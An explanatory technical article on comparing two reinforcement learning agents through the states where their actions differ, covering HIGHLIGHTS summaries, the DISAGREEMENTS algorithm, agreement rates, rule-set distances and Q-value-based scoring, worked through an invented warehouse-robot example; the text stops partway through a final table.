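# Comparing Two Reinforcement Learning Agents by the States Where They Disagree

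## Why separate summaries are a poor way to compare two agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road or a warehouse, and after each action it receives a number that measures how well the action turned out. Over many attempts, training shifts its behaviour towards actions that lead to a larger total. Two agents trained on the same task can behave differently because their developers rewarded different things, trained one for longer, or started them from different random numbers.

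A contrastive summary is a small set of clips or still states, drawn from both agents, that shows a person where the two would act differently. People might want one to choose between agents that can do the same job, or to notice that an agent is flawed before anyone relies on it. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) suggested that a person looking for an agent's blind spots should see the states where its decisions matter most, while a person choosing between agents should see the states where the agents disagree.

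### The basic terms, on one example

In an invented example, a robot carries crates through a warehouse to a packing station. It reaches a junction with a rack behind it. From there, it can get to the station in 20 seconds by a short aisle where people are packing, or in 30 seconds by a long, empty aisle.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, its load and whatever its sensors pick up. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, here taking the short aisle, taking the long aisle or reversing. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for delivering a crate, loses 1 for every ten seconds of driving, and loses 20 for a collision. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. The goal is to find a policy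 that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

To find such a policy, many agents learn Q-values. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition for a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and an action $a$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

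This is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; the warehouse example omits it to keep the arithmetic simple. At the junction, the short aisle has a Q-value of 10 − 2 = 8 and the long aisle 10 − 3 = 7. Reversing into the rack gives a reward of −20 and still leaves the short aisle to drive, so its Q-value is −20 + 8 = −12. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which here is the short aisle. The value of the state is that highest Q-value, 8.

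A trained agent's Q-values are estimates and can be wrong. Their scale also depends on the rewards. If a developer doubled every reward in the warehouse, every Q-value would double, but the robot would drive exactly as before. For both reasons, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that Q-values are difficult to compare between agents.

### What an average score leaves out

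Two agents can behave very differently and still earn the same average reward. The obvious way to compare them is to run each many times and see which collects more reward, but this can miss such differences. It is still a sensible start, and may be enough when one agent is plainly incompetent. Suppose one robot always takes the long aisle and earns 7 points per delivery. Another drives carelessly down the short aisle, earning 8 points on nineteen deliveries out of twenty and −12 on the twentieth, when it hits someone. Its average is (19 × 8 − 12) / 20, which is also 7.

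Hussing and colleagues cite earlier findings that separate training runs of one algorithm on one task can reach similar final scores yet produce policies that behave differently and fail in different ways. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) trained several agents on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent had half the training of their best player, and another had the full training but a weaker perception of oncoming cars. Over ten games each, the half-trained agent averaged about 50,000 points and the one with poor vision about 55,000, compared with 110,000 for the best player. The two lower scores are close, and a reader couldn't tell from them that one of the agents has trouble with traffic.

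An average score also measures success by one reward function, while the agent's user may care about something else. Amitai and Amir give the example of self-driving cars, where some buyers want safety above nearly everything and others would give up a little of it to arrive sooner. Ranking the cars by score can't settle that choice, because the buyers disagree about what the score should count. Developers face a similar problem in fields such as healthcare, where it is far from obvious what to reward and changing the reward function can alter behaviour unexpectedly, so they need to see what changed in the behaviour as well as whether the score went up.

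### Policy summaries and the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

So a person has to look at what the agents do, but cannot look at everything. Amir and colleagues note that a self-driving car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of many sensors, which combine in far more ways than anyone could review. Watching a long recording helps little, because most of it may show the car sitting in traffic. The usual compromise is a policy summary, a small set of clips or states that shows how an agent behaves across its task. Researchers call this a global explanation, whereas a local explanation accounts for a single decision. Policy summaries suit agents whose behaviour people can watch, such as robots and game players, better than they suit personal assistants.

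Everything then depends on which states go into the summary. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm of that name which selects states by importance. Their intuition comes from driving. Missing a turn in a city hardly matters if the next turn is as good, whereas missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour, so the exit is the more important state. They measured importance as the gap between the best and the worst action, by the agent's own Q-values:

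$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, computes this number at every step, and keeps a short list of the most important states. When a new state scores higher than the lowest entry on the list, it replaces that entry, and the algorithm saves a clip of the states around it because a single frame rarely makes sense without context. In experiments on Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations per agent and kept five clips of 40 states each, with ten of the 40 coming after the important state. They set a minimum distance between clips to prevent overlap. They also built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. Without this comparison, near-identical escapes from a ghost could fill the whole summary.

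Amir and Amir saw a weakness in their formula. It depends on the worst available action, and where an agent has many possible actions, one of them is likely to be a disaster that no competent agent would ever consider. Amitai and Amir therefore used a version from Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, who had adapted HIGHLIGHTS to agents that estimate Q-values with neural networks. This version subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead:

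$$Im(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \text{second-highest}_a\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The warehouse example shows how much the change matters. Elsewhere in the building, the robot comes to a crossing as a forklift approaches. It can expect 6 points if it brakes and waits, and 2 if it turns back and goes around. Driving on would earn 7, but the even chance of a collision lowers the expected score by 10, so the Q-value is 7 − 10 = −3.

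| State | Q-values of the three actions | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 8, 7, −12 | 20 | 1 |
| Crossing | 6, 2, −3 | 9 | 4 |

The original formula ranks the junction as more important than the crossing, only because the robot could back into a rack at the junction. The later formula puts the crossing first, which is surely closer to what a person would want to see.

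### What happens when two summaries stand side by side

Amitai and Amir argue that comparing two agents by watching a separate summary of each often fails, because the algorithm builds each summary without reference to the other agent.

The robot described so far is robot A. Robot B has the same rewards, except that its developer subtracts 3 points whenever it drives past people at work. At the junction, robot B's Q-values are 5 for the short aisle and 7 for the long one, so it takes the long aisle, and the importance score is 2. Nobody works near the crossing, and robot B's Q-values there are the same as robot A's, so the score is again 4. On every delivery that passes the junction, robot A drives among the packers and robot B keeps away from them. But if each summary has room for only one clip, both show the robot braking for the forklift at the crossing, and a viewer would conclude that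 the robots are alike.

Showing more clips does not solve the problem if the task contains enough states like the crossing. Amitai and Amir expect the problem to be common among capable agents, because some moments matter whoever is acting, such as reaching the goal or escaping a danger, and good agents will tend to make the same correct choice there. The importance formula favors those moments. It gives a low score to states where two options are nearly equally good, which are the states where a slight difference in reward or training is enough to make two agents choose differently.

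The summaries may also show different states, which is hardly more informative. If robot B's penalty rises from 3 to 6, the short aisle is now worth 2 to it, the gap at the junction grows to 5, and the junction replaces the crossing as its most important state. The viewer sees robot A braking for a forklift and robot B choosing an empty aisle. Both look careful, but the viewer needs to know whether robot A would also have chosen the empty aisle, and neither clip shows this. Amitai and Amir note that summaries covering different regions do not convey how the other agent would have acted in the same situation.

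Separate summaries are even less suited to spotting a flawed agent, because HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own judgement of what is important. Amir and Amir acknowledged that a weak agent might fail to recognise states that people would consider important. Suppose robot C cannot detect forklifts, and so estimates the value of driving on at the crossing as 7 and of braking as 6. The crossing then scores only 1 and will probably drop out of the summary, although the same defect makes robot C dangerous there. This is a reason to doubt the proposal by Amir and colleagues to use important states for finding blind spots and differences for choosing between agents. Comparing robot C's action at the crossing with that of a competent second agent could expose the defect at once.

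A comparison has to select states by whether the agents differ in them. Replaying each agent's most important states with the other agent in control would show what the other agent would have done, and it would reveal that robot C behaves differently, provided that robot A's summary includes the crossing. But it would not separate robots A and B in their original form, with the penalty at 3, because the crossing is at the top of both lists and both robots brake there.

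Separate summaries can still help people compare agents. Amir and Amir found that people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips picked the better Pac-Man player more often than people who watched randomly chosen clips, and Amitai and Amir confirmed in a preliminary experiment that such summaries help when Frogger agents differ substantially in skill. The argument against them is strongest for agents of similar competence, which are also the hardest to choose between by other means. Ofra Amir co-authored both works, and the 2018 paper on HIGHLIGHTS had already suggested that states in which two agents act differently might be more useful for comparing them. Amitai and Amir turned this suggestion into an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, which runs the two agents together to find such states. Such comparisons are still rare. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more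 than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted 29 works on policy summaries, only two of which aimed to compare policies.

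## What counts as a disagreement and how it is collected

A disagreement state is a state in which two agents would choose different actions. For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, Amitai and Amir write the condition as

$$\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$$

In the warehouse, the junction is a disagreement state for robots A and B because A takes the short aisle and B takes the long one. The crossing is not a disagreement state for them because both brake there, but it is one for robots A and C because C drives on.

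The definition covers only actions. Two agents can also differ in how they value states, but Amitai and Amir don't consider values until they rank the disagreements. Suppose robot B lost only half a point for passing people. The short aisle would be worth 7.5 to it and the long aisle 7, so it would take the short aisle as robot A does, and the two would no longer disagree at the junction. They would still value the aisles differently. If the long aisle took 24 seconds instead of 30, its value would rise to 7.6, and only robot B would switch to it.

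A program could test every state in a small task, but larger tasks have too many. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, use a simulated road intersection whose state consists of six numbers for each of up to fifteen vehicles, giving position, velocity and heading. Dividing each of those 90 numbers into only four ranges would still produce $4^{90}$, or about $10^{54}$, combinations. Many of them are physically impossible, but no computer could test all the rest. Amitai and Amir therefore look for disagreements only in states that the agents encounter when they run.

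### Running two agents together

Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, gives the two agents different roles. The Leader's actions drive the simulation, and the Disagreer supplies the action it would have taken in each state the Leader reaches. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program queries both agents for their action in the current state.
2. If the actions match, the Leader's action goes ahead and the simulation moves to the next state.
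3. If they differ, the program records the disagreement state and lets the Disagreer act alone for $h$ steps, saving every state it reaches.
4. The program then resets the simulator to the disagreement state. The Leader takes its own action there, and the run continues with the Disagreer following along until the next mismatch.

When the runs are over, the program pairs each of the Disagreer's branches with the stretch of the Leader's run that starts from the same state. Suppose the warehouse robots act every five seconds and $h$ is 4. With robot A leading, the program reaches the junction and finds a mismatch. Robot B drives down the long aisle for 20 seconds and gets two thirds of the way to the packing station. The simulator then goes back to the junction, and robot A drives down the short aisle and reaches the station within 20 seconds. Seeing the two stretches together shows a viewer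 what each robot chose and how far it got.

With robot A in the lead, however, the run itself never enters the long aisle. Suppose a fallen pallet sometimes blocks that aisle, and robot A would turn back where robot B would wait. Robot B may meet the pallet on one of its branches, but the program queries only the Disagreer during a branch, so it cannot detect that robot A would have acted differently. Amitai and Amir therefore repeat the procedure with the roles reversed. They add that the places a Leader goes are also informative, because they reflect what the agent prefers. The two passes produce two sets of disagreements, so participants in the Frogger experiment who watched disagreement summaries saw two videos for every pair of agents, one with each agent leading.

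Amitai and Amir used the algorithm on Frogger and on Highway, a simulator in which the agent drives a car through busy traffic on a road with several lanes. The car can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and it has no destination. These were the settings:

| Setting | Frogger | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Clips in the summary | 5 | 5 |
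| States in each clip | 10 | 20 |
| Steps after the disagreement state ($h$) | 5 | 10 |
| Most states that two clips may share | 3 | 5 |

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Each clip has the disagreement state near its middle and shows both agents at once, marked by rectangles of different colors.

Every mismatch adds $h$ steps of simulation. If two Highway agents disagreed in half of the states that the Leader visited, the program would simulate an average of five extra steps for each step of the Leader's run. Those extra steps take little computation in a small game but might take a lot in a detailed driving simulator.

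Disagreements also tend to occur at consecutive steps. Two driving agents that prefer different lanes may disagree at every step for as long as the Leader stays in its own lane, and each step would yield nearly the same clip. Amitai and Amir therefore require that no two clips in a summary begin or end at the same state, or share more states than the limit in the table. Within a single run, two Frogger clips must start at least seven steps apart, and two Highway clips at least fifteen. The algorithm also rejects a clip if both agents are in the same state one step before the end, since their paths have converged by then.

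### What the procedure takes for granted

The program has to be able to return to an earlier state and try again, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. If the task involves chance, some of the difference between the two outcomes can be luck. For example, another car might randomly brake during the Disagreer's branch but not during the Leader's. Restoring the simulator's random-number generator along with the state would reduce this problem, though the agents' own actions may soon change the traffic around them.

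Amitai and Amir also require both agents to be greedy and deterministic, so that each agent always chooses the same action in the same state. In their two domains, the agents choose among four hops in Frogger and five moves in Highway. Identifying a disagreement requires only the two chosen actions, so a developer could collect disagreements even if the agents' Q-values were unavailable. Amitai and Amir need the Q-values afterwards to rank the disagreements.

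### Hard cases for the definition

**Tied actions.** If robot B's penalty for passing people is exactly 1 point, both aisles are worth 7 to it, and its choice depends on how its program breaks ties, perhaps by taking whichever action comes first in a list. Two copies of this robot with differently ordered lists would disagree at the junction on every delivery, even though both value the two aisles equally.

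Exact ties should be unusual when a neural network estimates the Q-values, but near-ties are not unusual. A developer could count a mismatch only if each agent rates its own choice above the other agent's choice by more than some margin. The developer would need to choose the margin carefully, because even a margin of one point would remove the disagreement between robots A and B in their original form, where robot A rates the short aisle only 1 point above the long one. Q-values also have no common scale, so a margin that suits one agent may be far too wide or too narrow for another.

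**Different actions with the same effect.** Amitai and Amir describe two cars that overtake a third, one on the left and one on the right. Each agent estimates that the other's move is poor, but a few steps later both are in the same position and neither is worse off. The rule about the state before last removes such a pair if the paths have met by then. Veronese and colleagues give a related case from a simulated warehouse, where a robot can turn right once or left three times and end up facing the same way. Turning left takes two extra steps, so the two options are not quite equivalent.

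One possible refinement is to simulate each agent's action for a single step and compare the resulting states. This would identify actions that immediately lead to the same state, such as braking and waiting when a robot is already stationary. It would miss the equivalence in the overtaking example, where the cars' positions differ after one step and agree only later. This is partly why Amitai and Amir follow both agents for several steps.

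**Random and continuous choices.** Some agents choose their actions at random, with a set probability for each action. An agent that takes each aisle half the time would disagree with an identical copy of itself on half of its visits to the junction. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, two agents will almost never choose exactly the same number, so nearly every state counts as a disagreement, however small the difference.

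For such agents, a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, can replace the yes-or-no test. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when both agents assign the same probability to every action, and it grows as the actions that the first agent favors become less likely under the second. For continuous actions, an integral takes the place of the sum. Three invented pairs of robots at the junction show how it differs from a comparison of the most likely actions:

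| First robot (short, long) | Second robot (short, long) | Most likely actions | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49% | 49%, 51% | Different | 0.0008 |
| 90%, 10% | 60%, 40% | Same | 0.23 |
| 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | Different | 1.76 |

The yes-or-no test counts the first pair as a disagreement but not the second, even though the second pair's behavior would differ far more over a day of deliveries. The drawback of using the divergence is that someone has to choose how large it must be for a state to be collected.

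Hussing and colleagues used a symmetric version of this measure, since the formula above can give a different result when the agents swap places. They trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks, most of which involve moving a jointed body, with ten training runs per method. They then averaged the divergence between runs over the states that the trained policies visit, because agents need to be alike only in those states. Agents trained with the standard methods earned high rewards, but the divergence between runs was very large. On one task, which is to make a simulated cheetah run, one agent began with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

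Hussing and colleagues then changed the training to make separate runs more alike, and the divergence fell by about two orders of magnitude. This drop could be misleading, because their method encourages agents to spread probability over more actions, and wider distributions overlap more even if their centers don't move. So they also measured the distance between the actions the agents took at each step, and that fell too.

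**Agents that observe different things.** The Frogger agent with poor vision is an example. The simulator holds a single full state $s$, and each agent receives its own observation of it, $o_1(s)$ or $o_2(s)$, so the test becomes $\pi_1(o_1(s)) \neq \pi_2(o_2(s))$. This is easy to compute but harder to interpret. At the crossing, robot C, which cannot detect the forklift, would produce the same mismatch as a reckless robot that detected it and drove on anyway. The two robots would need different repairs.

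If the Disagreer is an agent with a memory, its memory fills with a history that the agent's own policy might never have produced. The action it gives at a disagreement state may then differ from the one it would choose if it had reached that state by itself.

### Counting agreement over whole runs

Even without these hard cases, Amitai and Amir found that the sets of disagreement states are typically too large for a person to explore. Training makes disagreements more common still, because an agent's preferred action in a state can change repeatedly as it trains, an effect researchers call policy churn. Hussing and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of the effect by Schaul and colleagues, and 2024 work by Tang and Berseth that reduced it. Veronese and colleagues extracted rules from agents at several points in training and found that the differences between the agents' rules kept shifting after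 the average reward had settled. Two copies of one agent, saved at different moments late in training, may therefore disagree without either being better.

A mismatch in one state says little, then, and it is tempting to count them all. The agreement rate is the share of $N$ sampled states in which two agents choose the same action:

$$A(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_1(s)=\pi_2(s)\right]$$

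The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The sample should include states from both agents' runs, for the same reason that DISAGREEMENTS swaps the agents' roles. Two agents with a high agreement rate can still differ in important ways. For example, if two robots both drive straight ahead in the same 95% of states but make opposite choices at every junction, they still agree 95% of the time.

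A low agreement rate is also hard to interpret. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The agents differed only in their random starting points. Two of them chose the same action in 51.38% of 10,000 new states, 5,000 from each agent's runs. Always predicting the push that each agent chose more often in the states from its own runs would have been right 51.32% of the time.

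Each agent almost always pushed in a single direction when given states from the other's runs. The first pushed one way 4,994 times out of 5,000, and the second pushed the other way every time. In its own runs, each agent split its pushes almost evenly between left and right, so a partner that always pushed the same way would match it about half the time. That rate of agreement alone would suggest that the agents act almost independently, which is how Liu describes them. Liu offers one possible explanation for the one-sided pushing, which is that the agents keep the cart and pole in different conditions and each would push steadily to one side in the other's. The agents also differed in skill, as the first reached the maximum score of 500 in later tests and the second averaged about 131.

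For this pair, 4,862 of the 10,000 states would count as disagreements under the definition. A viewer would probably learn very little from five clips chosen at random from so many, so DISAGREEMENTS ranks the disagreements by importance.

### Comparing rules instead of actions

Another way to compare two agents is to turn each one's behavior into a set of if-then rules and compare the sets. Liu divided each of CartPole's four measurements into four ranges, which gives 256 possible conditions. Liu included a rule such as "in this condition, push left" in an agent's set if the agent had pushed left in that condition at least eight times during training, and at least 70% of the times it met the condition. Liu then measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one.

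The two agents agreed only about half the time in new states, although they look rather similar by this measure. Their overlap was 0.58, close to the average of 0.56 over all pairs of the eight agents. The two sets had 77 conditions in common and gave the same action for each.

The gap may arise partly because each condition covers many states. Two agents can favor the same action across a condition overall but differ in most of the states within it that they meet later. The rules also came from training, when the agents were still learning and chose their actions partly at random, whereas the agreement test used the finished agents and their most likely actions.

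Liu's results on a second task, Acrobot, show how much it can matter whether rules are based on randomized training actions or greedy actions. In Acrobot, a two-jointed arm has to swing itself up, and scores closer to zero are better. Liu combined the rules of eight agents into one policy, which scored −443 with rules based on the training actions and −142 with rules based on the greedy actions. On CartPole, switching to greedy actions made the combined policy slightly worse, so it is unclear how much the choice of actions contributed to the gap between rules and behavior. Liu measured that gap for only one pair of agents on one small task, in a preprint. This shows that overlapping rules do not guarantee similar behavior, but not how often agents with overlapping rules behave differently.

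Veronese and colleagues separate the wording of rules from their consequences. They use inductive logic programming, a method that searches for short logical rules consistent with a set of examples, to describe what an agent does. Their syntactic distance compares the conditions that two rule sets attach to the same action. It is 1 minus the Jaccard index of those conditions, so it is 0 when the conditions are identical and 1 when they have none in common. Their semantic distance compares what follows from the two rule sets, $H_1$ and $H_2$, in the same situation $c$:

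$$\delta(c; H_1,H_2) = 1 - \frac{|C_1(c)\cap C_2(c)|}{|C_1(c)\cup C_2(c)|}$$

Here $C_1(c)$ and $C_2(c)$ are the conclusions each rule set yields, such as "go forward". Veronese and colleagues average the result over many situations. Suppose one warehouse robot follows the rule "take the long aisle if people are in the short aisle", and another follows "take the long aisle if the short aisle is not empty". If only people ever occupy the short aisle, the syntactic distance between these rules is 1 and the semantic distance is 0.

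Something similar happened when two robots were trained to fetch shelves together in a simulated warehouse. During training, the syntactic distance between the robots did not fall significantly, while the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. The robots' rules came to produce more similar actions, though they were still worded differently. The semantic distance is more useful for choosing between agents.

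The distance between two rule sets still compares descriptions of the agents, not the agents themselves. Veronese and colleagues checked how often an agent's action was one its rules would have produced. In the warehouse, this share rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. When the rules miss most of what an agent does, a small distance between rule sets is weak evidence that the agents behave alike. The agreement rate avoids this problem because it uses the agents' own actions.

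Two agents can also be a large distance apart without either being at fault. In a second task, two agents had to guard a target from an opponent that did not know which of two landmarks was the target. The semantic distance between the two guards was nearly as large as the distance between a guard and the opponent. Veronese and colleagues think the guards had most likely divided the work, with each covering a different landmark.

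## Scoring how much a disagreement matters

Amitai and Amir rank the disagreement states by a disagreement score calculated from the agents' own Q-values. The developer doesn't have to define good play separately, but errors in the agents' estimates affect the ranking, as they do with HIGHLIGHTS.

### Putting two agents on one scale

Adding two agents' Q-values can mislead because Q-values have no common scale. Suppose one warehouse robot's Q-values run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 10, only because their developers chose different rewards. The first robot values two situations at 80 and 50, and the second values them at 5 and 9. The raw totals are 85 and 59, which put the first situation well ahead, but the second robot's values hardly affect this result.

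Amitai and Amir therefore rescale each agent's Q-values so that they run from 0 to 1:

$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

Here $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest Q-values that the agent gives to any action in any state, so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In a large task, the program can look for these extremes in only the states it has encountered. In the example, the first robot's values become 0.8 and 0.5, and the second robot's become 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are now 1.3 and 1.4, so the second situation scores slightly higher.

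Multiplying all of an agent's Q-values by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result of the min-max formula. Amitai and Amir mention that other techniques exist, and an earlier version of their paper used one of them, dividing each Q-value by the agent's largest absolute Q-value. That division doesn't remove an added constant. If a driving agent receives a point for every step without a crash, its Q-values might all lie between 90 and 100. Dividing them by 100 puts them between 0.9 and 1, whereas the min-max formula spreads them from 0 to 1.

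Min-max rescaling has its own drawback, because it treats the gap between an agent's worst and best outcomes as equally important for both agents. If one robot has met nothing worse than a short delay and the other has hit people, both get the same range, so a few seconds lost by the first can count as much as a collision by the second.

### Why the score compares paths

With the values on one scale, the simplest score would look only at the disagreement state. The earlier version of the paper contains such a score, called BetTY, short for "Better Than You". It starts from an agent's confidence in an action, defined as that action's share of the total value of all the available actions:

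$$C(s,a) = \frac{Q'(s,a)}{\sum_i Q'(s,a_i)}$$

BetTY measures how much more confident each agent is in its own action than in the other agent's, then adds the two differences. The score is therefore high when each agent rates the other's choice as poor. Amitai and Amir illustrate a low score with two agents heading for a spot above them and to the right. One goes up first and the other goes right first, and each presumably rates the other's move about as highly as its own.

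The formula's "confidence" is a probability only if no Q-value is negative. Robot A's Q-values at the junction are 8, 7 and −12, which add up to 3, so its confidence in the short aisle would be 8/3, or 267%. Dividing by the largest absolute value, as the earlier version did, doesn't help because the signs stay the same. Min-max rescaling would fix this.

Amitai and Amir objected to scoring single states for a different reason: the agents' estimates may be wrong, and nothing at the disagreement state reveals this. BetTY would give a high rank to the clip of the two cars that overtake a third on opposite sides, even though the cars are soon in the same position. So they compare the states that the agents reach after $h$ steps.

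### The last-state score

An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, $V^{Ag}(s) = \max_a Q'^{Ag}(s,a)$. Since the agents may value the same state differently, Amitai and Amir add the Leader's value to the Disagreer's:

$$V(s) = V^{L}(s) + V^{D}(s)$$

The last-state score is the absolute difference between these sums at the two end states:

$$Im = \left| V\big(s^{\pi_L}_{+h}\big) - V\big(s^{\pi_D}_{+h}\big) \right|$$

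Here $s^{\pi_L}_{+h}$ and $s^{\pi_D}_{+h}$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach $h$ steps after the disagreement. The score can range from 0 to 2. It is 0 if both agents reach the same state, however strongly they disagreed at the start.

Suppose the two agents value end state 1 at 0.8 and 0.7, and end state 2 at 0.5 and 0.6. The sums are 1.5 and 1.1, which differ by 0.4, so the score is 0.4. The score is large because both agents value end state 1 more, so their differences of 0.3 and 0.1 add together.

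Now suppose each agent values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. The two agents' values sum to 1.3 for each end state, so the score is 0. Each agent's values differ widely between the end states, but the differences have opposite signs and cancel. Two cars could produce this result if one had learned to keep its distance and the other to drive fast.

The last-state score therefore favors differences that both agents would rate as better or worse, while pure differences in preference cancel out. This helps identify the more competent of two agents, but it is a serious omission for a buyer who wants to know which car drives more cautiously. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements by the same procedure but aims to compare the agents' preferences, for which BetTY's notion of confidence is a more natural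 starting point.

Rewriting the formula makes the role of the rescaling clearer. Let $\Delta_L$ be the Leader's original, unscaled value for its own end state minus its value for the Disagreer's end state, and let $\Delta_D$ be the same difference in the Disagreer's values. Let $R_L$ and $R_D$ be the distances between each agent's highest and lowest Q-values. The minimum subtracted in the rescaling then cancels, which leaves:

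$$Im = \left| \frac{\Delta_L}{R_L} + \frac{\Delta_D}{R_D} \right|$$

If the two differences have the same sign, they reinforce each other, and otherwise they cancel at least partly. The ranges determine how much weight each agent's evaluation gets.

The value of a state covers only the reward still to come, so the last-state score ignores whatever the agents gained or lost during the $h$ steps. At the warehouse junction, robot A delivers its crate within 20 seconds. If the episode ends on delivery, its end state is worth 0. Robot B still has ten seconds to drive, so its end state is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to both robots. The score would strongly favor robot B's position, even though robot A has already earned the 10 points that robot B has yet to earn.

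A collision can disappear in the same way. If robot A hits someone, loses 20 points and then drives on as usual, the value of its last state shows no trace of the accident. A developer could correct this by adding the rewards from the $h$ steps to a discounted value for the last state, using the same scale for both:

$$G_h = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h V(s_{+h})$$

If an agent's Q-values are accurate, the other agent's path should not turn out better on average, as measured by the first agent's rewards. So when the rewards are included and both agents rate the same path higher, the agent that chose the other path either misjudged its choice or was unlucky.

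Amitai and Amir also mention scoring a path by the average or sum of the values of all its states. An average would reflect danger that has passed by the last step, such as several seconds spent close behind another car. But it would also give some weight to detours that make no difference by the end of the path, which the last-state score ignores. Amitai and Amir tested several methods and used the last-state score for the summaries in their experiments.

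### What a complete score would measure

A person choosing between two agents by expected reward wants to know how much each disagreement contributes to the difference in their totals. The performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives this contribution exactly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma to study how mistaken beliefs about an agent affect its training.

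Let $J(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from the start of an episode. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it improves on what a policy would normally do:

$$A^{\pi_2}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_2}(s,a) - V^{\pi_2}(s)$$

Here the values are the true expected rewards for following $\pi_2$, on their original scale. The lemma compares two policies by letting $\pi_1$ run and calculating, at each state it reaches, what $\pi_2$ would gain or lose by taking $\pi_1$'s action once and then returning to its own policy:

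$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_1},\, a \sim \pi_1}\left[A^{\pi_2}(s,a)\right]$$

The visitation frequency $d^{\pi_1}(s)$ is the share of its time that $\pi_1$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. These shares add up to 1, but the weights of the steps in a run add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing the average advantage per step by $1-\gamma$ gives the total for the run.

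The proof is short. At step $t$ of a run, the advantage of $\pi_1$'s action is, on average, $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi_2}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi_2}(s_t)$. Discounting these terms and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \gamma V^{\pi_2}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi_2}(s_t)\right) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t - V^{\pi_2}(s_0)$$

because the value added at each step cancels the value subtracted at the next. On the right is the reward that $\pi_1$ collects minus the reward that $\pi_2$ could expect from the same starting point.

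If both policies are deterministic and choose the same action in a state, the advantage there is zero. Only the set of disagreement states, $\mathbb{D}$, remains:

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s \in \mathbb{D}} d^{\pi_1}(s)\left[Q^{\pi_2}(s,\pi_1(s)) - Q^{\pi_2}(s,\pi_2(s))\right]$$

Disagreement states together account for the whole difference in expected reward, which is a good reason to collect them. The last-state score leaves out how often the agents reach a state and which agent has the better action there.

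The lemma requires a single reward function. Taking the short aisle instead of the long one at the junction gains 8 − 7 = 1 point per delivery under robot A's rewards but loses 7 − 5 = 2 points under robot B's. Each robot is better under its own reward function, and mathematics can't determine which function to use.

The formula uses the visitation frequencies of $\pi_1$ and the Q-values of $\pi_2$, which are easy to mix up. Suppose a fourth robot has robot A's rewards but always takes the long aisle, for a total of 7. If someone put it in the short aisle, it would drive past the packers without slowing down and have an even chance of a collision, so its expected total would be 8 − 10 = −2. Robot A takes the short aisle, slows down where it should, and earns 8, which is 1 point more per delivery than the fourth robot earns in the long aisle.

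The robots disagree at the junction and would disagree again at the entrance to the short aisle. To keep the sums simple, assume that no time passes between the two and ignore discounting. The table gives robot A's lead in points:

| Visits from | Q-values from | Lead at the junction | Lead in the short aisle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Fourth robot | −2 − 7 = −9 | 8 − (−2) = 10 | 1 |
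| Fourth robot | Robot A | 8 − 7 = 1 | Never visited | 1 |
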